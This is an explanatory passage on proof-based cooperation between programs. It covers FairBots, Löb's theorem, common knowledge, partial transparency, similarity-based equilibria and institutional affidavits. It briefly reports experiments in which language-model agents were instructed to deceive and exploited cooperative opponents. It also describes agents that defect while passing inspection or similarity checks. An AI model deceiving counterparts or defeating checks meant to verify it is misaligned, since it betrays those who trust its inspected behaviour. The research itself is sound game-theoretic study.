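The two generals could never attack because they could not get common knowledge. Two FairBots cooperate once each finds one proof about the other, and neither checks what the other can prove about it. Proof may therefore seem to allow cooperation without common knowledge.

### Knowing and proving

Suppose Alice and Bob are people, and each cooperates exactly when they know that the other will. With A for "Alice cooperates" and B for "Bob cooperates", their rules are

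A ↔ Alice knows B, and B ↔ Bob knows A.

In the partition model, whatever anyone knows is true, so in every state Alice and Bob either both cooperate or both defect. Let P be the event that both cooperate. The rules hold exactly when both know P whenever P occurs, which makes P a public event. So whenever they cooperate, they have common knowledge that they do. But any public event satisfies the rules, so Alice and Bob could always cooperate, with each always knowing that the other will, or never cooperate, since neither can then know that the other will.

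If we replace "knows" with "can prove in Peano Arithmetic (PA)", the rules become those of two FairBots, and by Löb's theorem mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome. The results differ because the partition model assumes that whatever is known is true, whereas PA can prove the corresponding principle about its own proofs, □φ → φ, only for sentences φ that it can already prove.

In the partition model, Alice never rules out the actual state. If she and Bob are both defecting, she considers a state possible in which both defect, in which Bob considers such a state possible, and so on without end. Nothing in this chain makes anyone cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's theorem requires every such chain to end. The numbered worlds used to work out FairBot's behaviour meet this requirement, since every chain stops at world 0 at the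 latest. The FairBots cooperate in world 0, and as a result they cooperate in each higher world in turn. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, so the programs cooperate partly because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

### Why ordinary beliefs may be different

People usually trust that what they believe is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that this conflicts with Löb's theorem. Suppose Alice is sure that she does not believe any contradiction. Then she believes "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", because she thinks the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for her beliefs, she would have to believe the contradiction. The standard logic of belief assumes that agents are consistent and sure of it, so Löb's theorem cannot hold for the agents that this logic describes.

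In *Open technical problem*, Critch gives an informal version of the theorem for beliefs: if people believe that a prophecy would come true if they believed it, they will believe it. Bank runs suggest that people don't always reason this way. Every depositor may accept that the bank would survive if they all believed it would, and still queue to withdraw their money.

Ahrenbach thinks the standard logics of knowledge and belief have a problem anyway. People can think about self-referential sentences, and these, together with positive introspection and the other usual assumptions, are enough to derive Löb's theorem. He therefore proposes logics without positive introspection, but leaves open whether agents who follow them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

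Even without positive introspection, knowledge leads to a contradiction. If Alice knew the sentence "Alice does not know this sentence", it would be true, and so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know it, which makes it true. But Alice can follow this argument, so she has proved the sentence and does know it. The argument assumes only that what Alice knows is true and that she knows what she has proved. The partition model avoids the contradiction because no event in the model corresponds to the sentence. PA avoids it because PA cannot prove the first step, from "PA proves this sentence" to "this sentence is true".

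### Every level from one proof

When two FairBots cooperate, a hierarchy much like that of common knowledge still holds. Let C be "both programs cooperate". Since PA proves C, it also proves □C, and therefore □□C, and so on. PA can prove by induction, in one finite proof, that every sentence on this list is provable. Neither program had to work through the list before acting.

These levels of provability within one system do not automatically give two agents the corresponding levels of knowledge about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen the proof of C, and both trust PA. Then Alice knows C. To know that Bob knows C, she must also know that he has seen the proof and trusts PA. For the next level, she must know that he knows the same about her. If it is common knowledge between them that both have seen the proof and trust PA, then C is common knowledge too. The proof then works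 like a basis for common knowledge in Lewis's sense, with PA as the shared standard of reasoning.

### What the game has to provide

FairBot needs its opponent's real source code. If Bob could show Alice's program a FairBot while running a DefectBot, her program's proof would be about the wrong opponent. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other program observes, and neither player randomises over programs, the equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

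The handshake also needs proof systems that have enough in common. It doesn't require them to be sound, but protection from exploitation does. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that an agent must believe its own logic is sound to act confidently on its conclusions, although the logic cannot prove this. Alice likewise has to trust PA before she can be confident that nobody will exploit her FairBot.

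Finally, the players have to expect each other to submit suitable programs. Duclaux and colleagues assume that the set of permitted programs is common knowledge. They also prove that two DefectBots remain an equilibrium no matter how much the programs observe about each other.

But Alice needs only very weak expectations about Bob. If he submits a DefectBot, she gets 0 whether she submits a FairBot or a DefectBot. If he submits a FairBot, she gets 2 with a FairBot and 0 with a DefectBot. If these are his only options, even a slight chance that he will submit a FairBot is enough reason for her to submit one. He might also submit a CooperateBot, in which case she would get 3 with a DefectBot and only 2 with a FairBot. FairBot is still the better choice if she thinks Bob is more than half as likely to submit a FairBot as a CooperateBot. In the meeting game, she had to be at least two-thirds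 sure of him because she would lose something by going out alone, whereas submitting a FairBot against a defector uses only computing time.

### A corrupted copy

The requirement that each program have its opponent's real code is much harder to relax. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit FairBots. Alice's program always receives an exact copy of Bob's code, but Bob's program has a 1% chance of receiving a garbled copy of Alice's. If that happens, it can't prove anything about her program, so it defects. Both programs have a correct description of these rules, and each looks for a proof of what the other will actually do.

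1. Bob's program cooperates only if its copy is intact.
2. Whether the copy is intact depends on chance, so a sound system cannot prove that it is.
3. There is therefore no proof that Bob's program cooperates, and Alice's FairBot defects.
4. Since Alice's FairBot defects, there is no proof that it cooperates. Bob's FairBot defects too, even when its copy is intact.

With a 1% chance of error, programs that were certain to cooperate are now certain to defect. This is the unreliable messenger problem again, and the first half of the proof about the generals explains the result. If neither program ever cooperates alone, then whenever both cooperate, they have common knowledge that they do, in Halpern and Moses's sense of knowledge for machines. Common knowledge is impossible here because Alice's program cannot detect whether Bob's copy is intact. A confirmation that might get lost would not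 help, just as it did not help the generals.

As with the generals, cooperation is possible if Alice accepts some risk. Suppose her program looks for a proof that Bob's will cooperate with probability at least 0.99, while Bob's is still a FairBot. The handshake then works as before, except that "cooperates if its copy is intact" replaces "cooperates" for Bob's program. Alice's program always cooperates and Bob's does so 99% of the time, so Alice averages 1.97 and Bob 2.01. Neither can do better by submitting a different program, because Bob's program defects unless Alice's is certain to cooperate, and Alice's defects if Bob's would defect more often than the errors already make it.

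This equilibrium depends on setting the threshold to match the error rate. If Alice's program accepted a probability of 0.9, Bob could submit one that deliberately defected often enough to raise its total defection rate to 10%. He would then average 2.1 and Alice 1.7. Duclaux and colleagues describe a similar program, TauDupocBot, which receives a probability for each program it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs that provably cooperate with it is high enough. They note that it is no longer unexploitable, because the probabilities it receives may be misleading.

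Bob's program could instead cooperate when it gets a garbled copy. PA can then prove that Bob's program cooperates if Alice's cooperation is provable, whatever happens to the copy, so the handshake works and both programs always cooperate. If Alice switched to an ordinary DefectBot, she would average only 0.03. But she could get 3 every time by submitting a defecting program written to look like a garbled copy.

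### Has the regress gone, or only moved?

Critch argues in *Open technical problem* that Löb's theorem lets agents "sidestep the need to mentally simulate each other", because they can rely on arguments that make their own conclusions true. On this view, proof removes the regress, because FairBot needs only one proof about its opponent and never has to consider what the opponent expects of it. Agents also don't have to assume that others are rational, as the players in the electronic mail game did, because a program's code determines what it will do.

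The opposing view is that the rules of the game already contain the common knowledge. Once each program has an exact copy of the other, the only remaining uncertainty is about the result of a calculation. The partition model ignores the difficulty of calculating, so it would represent the situation as a single state, in which every truth is common knowledge. The exchange of code is a public event, and cooperation by proof fails when the exchange is not public.

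Both views seem right, but about different kinds of doubt. Alice may be unsure what Bob has seen, or unsure what he will conclude from it. Proof doesn't resolve the first doubt, which stopped the generals. It does resolve the second, which common knowledge of the setting alone would not. If two people each cooperate exactly when they know the other will, they could have common knowledge of each other's rules and still both defect.

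### An implicit invitation

People cannot read each other's source code, but they can work out what follows from what someone has said. Critch applies Löb's argument to ordinary language in *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language*. Suppose Bob is giving a party and sends Alice an odd message: "If you're implicitly invited, then you're invited." Here "implicit" means "implied by things Alice knows". To show that she is invited, Critch uses the sentence

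Ψ: If this sentence is implicit, then Alice is invited.

1. Suppose Ψ is implicit. Alice could discover this by working through the steps, so it is also implicit that Ψ is implicit. Together with Ψ, this implies that she is invited. So if Ψ is implicit, she is implicitly invited.
2. By Bob's message, if she is implicitly invited, she is invited. So if Ψ is implicit, she is invited.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is Ψ itself, so Ψ is true.
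4. Alice has derived Ψ from things she knows, so Ψ is implicit.
5. By steps 2 and 4, she is invited.

"Implicit" replaces "provable". Step 4 corresponds to the rule that if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable, and step 1 relies on a counterpart of □φ → □□φ. Critch warns that the argument is not a theorem about real people, who may accept the premises and remain unconvinced.

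A more serious problem is that whatever follows from things Alice knows is true. If she is implicitly invited, then she is invited, whether or not Bob writes to her. His message therefore adds nothing, and the same argument would prove that she is invited to every party. Critch addresses a related worry, that sentences about their own truth lead to paradox, by replying that being implicit is different from being true. But the argument needs only that being implicit guarantees being true, which Alice can see.

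A better reply is to define "implicit" as following from a fixed list of premises, such as the house rules and Bob's message, none of which states that everything on the list is true. The argument then works much as it does in PA. But people who rely on a list of premises normally assume that the premises are true, and would find it hard to reason without that assumption.

People may also disagree about what follows from a message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that provability in a fixed theory, unlike knowledge, has a unique and unproblematic meaning. But what Alice takes a message to imply depends on her background beliefs, so Lewis's problem of shared standards returns. Even if she turns up, she may just have taken the message as a hint.

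The argument might still be useful for wording promises. If Alice and Bob each say "I'll go if and only if you go", they keep their word whether both go or both stay at home. Suppose each says instead, "I'll go if it follows from what we've said that you'll go." The argument for two FairBots shows that it does follow, so both have to go. In practice, they would probably find it easier to sign one agreement that takes effect when both have signed.

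In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor advises real groups to let a few leaders whom members can understand and trust judge when everyone is on board. Members should also build trust with one another, so that they can rely on each other's judgement of the group, and raise the alarm if they find something important that they cannot check. Since a colleague's judgement is evidence and not proof, a group that follows this advice can expect common p-belief at best.

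## Could agents of realistic complexity cooperate by proof?

The programs discussed so far are each a few lines long, and their designers share the complete code. People have no source code to share. Levine notes that they have only partial access to one another's intentions, through cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, and that they use contracts, treaties and audits to make commitments credible. A company has written rules, but its staff interpret them and sometimes ignore them. A neural network is completely described by the numbers (weights) that determine its output, but there may be billions of them, and nobody can simply read off what the network will do. A proof about its output would probably have to follow the whole calculation step by step.

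### What the other side can detect

Duclaux and colleagues model partial knowledge by giving Alice's program a belief instead of Bob's source code. The belief assigns a probability to each program Bob might have submitted, and Bob's actual program determines which belief Alice's program receives. The model reduces to the usual program game if the belief always gives the actual program probability 1, and to the original game if the belief is the same whatever Bob submits, since Alice's program then receives no information about his choice.

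Between these extremes, much depends on whether Bob can change what his program does without changing what Alice's program observes. He has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program he might submit, any belief it might receive and any action he might want, there is another program that takes that action when it receives that belief and gives Alice's program the same belief about him as the original did.

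When both players have undetectable deviations, only the original game's equilibrium outcomes remain. The proof is short. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if neither player randomises over programs, it goes as follows.

1. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate.
2. Bob replaces his program with one that looks the same to Alice's program but defects.
3. Alice's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
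4. Bob now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The argument shows that even if only one player, say Bob, has undetectable deviations, he defects in any such equilibrium. Alice then does better by defecting too, which she can always do by submitting a DefectBot.

Testing a program without reading it does not show what the program will do in untested cases. If Alice runs Bob's program on a hundred test cases, he can change what it does in every other case without changing the results she sees. The tests deter him from defecting only if his program cannot distinguish them from the real game.

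### How much transparency is enough?

Most real signals reveal only part of an agent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues studied this partial transparency with the eight programs for which they had already worked out the equilibria under full transparency: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD and the four that run their opponent's code against test programs.

Like TauDupocBot, each program now adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution.

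The beliefs give the highest probability to the actual opponent and less to programs that differ more from it. Duclaux and colleagues measured difference in two ways. The behavioural signal counts how many of the eight programs the two being compared treat differently. The syntactic signal counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer one.

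Transparency here means the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. For example, if the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, a signal that always narrows the possibilities to four has a transparency of 1/3. The table shows the lowest transparency, to the nearest hundredth, at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
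|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful programs spread. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural signal. In those ranges, they cycled without settling, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

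At a caution of 1, full cooperation requires complete transparency, much as any chance of a lost message stops the generals from coordinating their attack. At lower levels of caution, surprisingly little information is enough. A transparency of 0.14 is less than half of what the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question would provide.

However, proof does not always determine whether agents cooperate. Suppose two FairBots meet when the behavioural signal has a transparency of about 0.54. Each assigns a probability of 67% to facing FairBot, 9% each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPOD, 3% to DefectBot, and 2% in total to the other three programs. FairBot would cooperate with FairBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to 77%, so two FairBots cooperate at a caution of 0.7 but defect at 0.8. Two TitForTatBots do cooperate at 0.8, because each is 86% sure of facing a program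 it would cooperate with. They also form an equilibrium, which they don't under full transparency because OBot can exploit them. The less transparent signal makes TitForTatBot just unsure enough about OBot to defect against it.

The thresholds depend heavily on the small set of programs. Unless the signal reveals nothing, every program gets a belief in which its actual opponent is the most likely one. A program that considered only the most likely opponent would therefore have complete transparency even at a level of 0.01. The thresholds measure how much information programs with this voting rule need, and a cleverer rule might need far less.

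In other ways the set makes cooperation too easy. Bob can't write a ninth program designed to look like FairBot and defect. Changing one word in a thousand-word program would barely affect the syntactic signal, even if the new word were "defect". All the programs also have the same caution, so neither player can exploit a trusting opponent by being slightly less trusting. The figures are also based on the assumption that, in the undecided pairs, the proofs that a search fails do not fit within the budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears and disappears at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

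Partial transparency can also help players who don't submit programs. Critch and colleagues cite work by Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Valerio Capraro on "translucent" players, who may partly see through one another and so have more opportunities to cooperate. Those results assume common knowledge that the players are rational and would still be rational if they acted differently. Critch and colleagues think this assumption is probably unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions.

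### Cooperating with similar agents

When two neural networks each take the whole of the other as input, at least one of them needs an input at least as large as itself. Most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each agent a single number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand.

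Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with 1 added to every payoff. Alice and Bob each submit a threshold, and each agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

If both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the error never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. Suppose Alice lowers hers to 0.9 to defect sometimes, which makes the gap 0.1. Her agent cooperates if 0.1 plus the error is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. Bob's cooperates if 0.1 plus the error is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time. Cooperating reduces the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so Alice averages 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, down from 2. In general, lowering her threshold by x, up to 0.5, reduces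 her average by x, and lowering it further reduces her average even more.

Alice's choice of threshold affects what Bob's agent does because it changes the number his agent observes, whereas in Rapoport's argument about players who choose alike, neither player's choice affects the other's.

The two agents still have to choose the same threshold. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and at 0.3 each agent cooperates only 30% of the time. Which thresholds are possible also depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and cooperating gives the other agent only twice what the cooperator gives up, the shared threshold can't be higher than the most common error, so each agent cooperates at most half the time.

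Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can sustain every outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure for themselves. The measure in their proof is 0 if the players submit exactly the intended pair of policies and 1 otherwise, so it amounts to the exact-copy check. More natural measures allow fewer outcomes. For a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also prove that the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets a few further conditions. This avoids the lopsided equilibria that Tennenholtz's programs permit.

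They also trained neural networks to play games of this kind. Networks that started at random and repeatedly adapted to each other usually ended up defecting. Cooperation emerged only if the networks were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents. Pairs trained this way then reached partly cooperative equilibria.

The agents need a similarity score they can trust, which might come from a mediator or from evidence that both agents came from the same code base. In the threshold example, Bob can't defect more often without becoming measurably different. With a real network, he might be able to adjust the weights so that the network defects but still scores as similar. If he can always do this, his deviations are undetectable and cooperation breaks down.

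### Confidence without proof

A program that has not found a proof in time may still have good reason to expect cooperation. Levine suggests *logical induction*, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats each statement as a share and sets a new price for it every day, while a slow process publishes theorems. The prices must prevent any trader who risks a limited amount, and whose strategy is computable in polynomial time, from making unlimited profits. The price of "Bob's program cooperates" then represents how confident Alice's program should be.

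This is a sensible way to form expectations, but it may not lead to cooperation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs each cooperate if the price of the other's cooperation is above 0.9. The prices turn out to be right if both are high, because both programs then cooperate, but also if both are low, because both then defect. The rule about traders allows either outcome, whereas Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. The rule also limits only total profits over the long run, so the price on any particular day may be badly wrong, which is a problem if the game is played only once.

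Critch and colleagues make a smaller change, keeping the proof but allowing random actions. Their program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. The bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that two copies with large budgets both find the proof. If q is 0.95, they both cooperate at least 90% of the time, however their random choices are related, and 90.25% if the choices are independent. The program therefore needs a proof about its opponent's code, but doesn't need to be certain what its opponent will do.

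Critch and colleagues also suggest that the results may extend to agents that form beliefs without formal logic. Such an agent must be able to express numbers and calculations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about its own derivations and the resources they use. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. But the theorem also depends on the quality of the derivations. If an agent can convince itself equally well that Bob will cooperate and that Bob will defect, it learns very little from the existence of an argument for cooperation.

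### Language models that read programs

Language models can read code and predict what it will do without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how accurate these predictions are. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and in a further version scrambled every name in the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. They told every model to reason step by step except o4-mini, which reasons before it answers without being told to.

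| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

The models evidently did more than recognise famous strategies by name. They did worse on strategies that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but this task is easier than the one FairBot faces. The opponent in the test always cooperates and reads nothing, so the models never had to predict a program that was predicting them. Errors also matter more in a game than in a test, because if a model misjudges one program in eight, Bob can look for a defecting program that it misjudges and submit it.

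In a second experiment, agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. After each match, the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs. The experimenters repeated this ten-match series ten times. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

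Agents of every type generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that tried each possible move, simulated its opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate how populations of the three types would change over time. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive agents.

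It is not clear that reading code helped the models cooperate. Programs inspected their opponent's code much more in the first match than afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat, which cooperates in repeated play without reading any code. The models had probably seen a lot of writing about tit for tat in training, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. A fairer test of cooperation through transparency would use a single round and compare agents that can read each other's programs with agents that can't.

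Language models might be more useful for finding proofs than for replacing them. Critch's theorem holds whatever order FairBot examines proofs in. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with a good search method could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, though nobody knows how large a budget they would need. A language model could suggest proofs and a conventional checker could verify them, so a bad suggestion would waste time but could not lead FairBot to cooperate with a defector. This helps only if the opponent is a program about which short proofs exist. Alice and Bob could each use a neural network to write such a program, as the agents in the experiment did, and submit the program instead of the network.

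### Institutions that publish their rules

Companies and governments already act partly through written rules that others can read. Critch and colleagues treat this as a real case of agents with visible source code, and propose a document, the "cooperative affidavit", that two institutions might sign. Each institution first adopts a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. Each then inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and they attach the findings to the affidavit. Its argument is roughly as follows.

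1. This document and the attached findings amount to a prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read and understand it, so each institution can tell that the other will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it can tell this.
4. Therefore both will cooperate.

The argument is circular, but so is the argument for cooperation between two FairBots, which Löb's theorem makes valid. The affidavit only triggers policies that the institutions already have. It is not a contract, because it imposes no penalty on an institution that breaks it. Critch and colleagues add that institutions whose conduct is easy to verify benefit from inspection, since a FairBot-like partner won't cooperate with an institution it can't understand.

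The analogy is weakest at the second step. If the members of one institution read the affidavit and remain doubtful, that institution will not cooperate, and the other may be right to doubt it. Two FairBots cannot get stuck like this, but the logic does not rule it out for people. The affidavit might still work by giving both sides something definite to expect, as Alice's text about the café did. Critch and colleagues say that the inspection records must be adequate to create common knowledge of the two policies. This brings back the problem of achieving common knowledge, which proof seemed to avoid, although common p-belief might be enough for institutions willing to accept some risk.

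Inspectors also see records and interviews, not the process that will make the decision. A manager can follow the published rules until following them requires a sacrifice. If outsiders can't tell such a manager from an honest one, the institution has undetectable deviations. Even an honest institution may change its rules after the inspection, whereas a submitted program stays the same.

Institutions usually have easier ways to cooperate than by proof. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes how they can repeat a game or link it to others, as countries do in trade negotiations, or use outside incentives and binding commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, and neither side has to understand how the other makes decisions. When two companies with published rules cooperate,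 a court or the prospect of future business may explain it better than the rules do. The affidavit would be most useful to parties that have no court to turn to and are unlikely to deal with each other again, but they may be the least willing to open their files.
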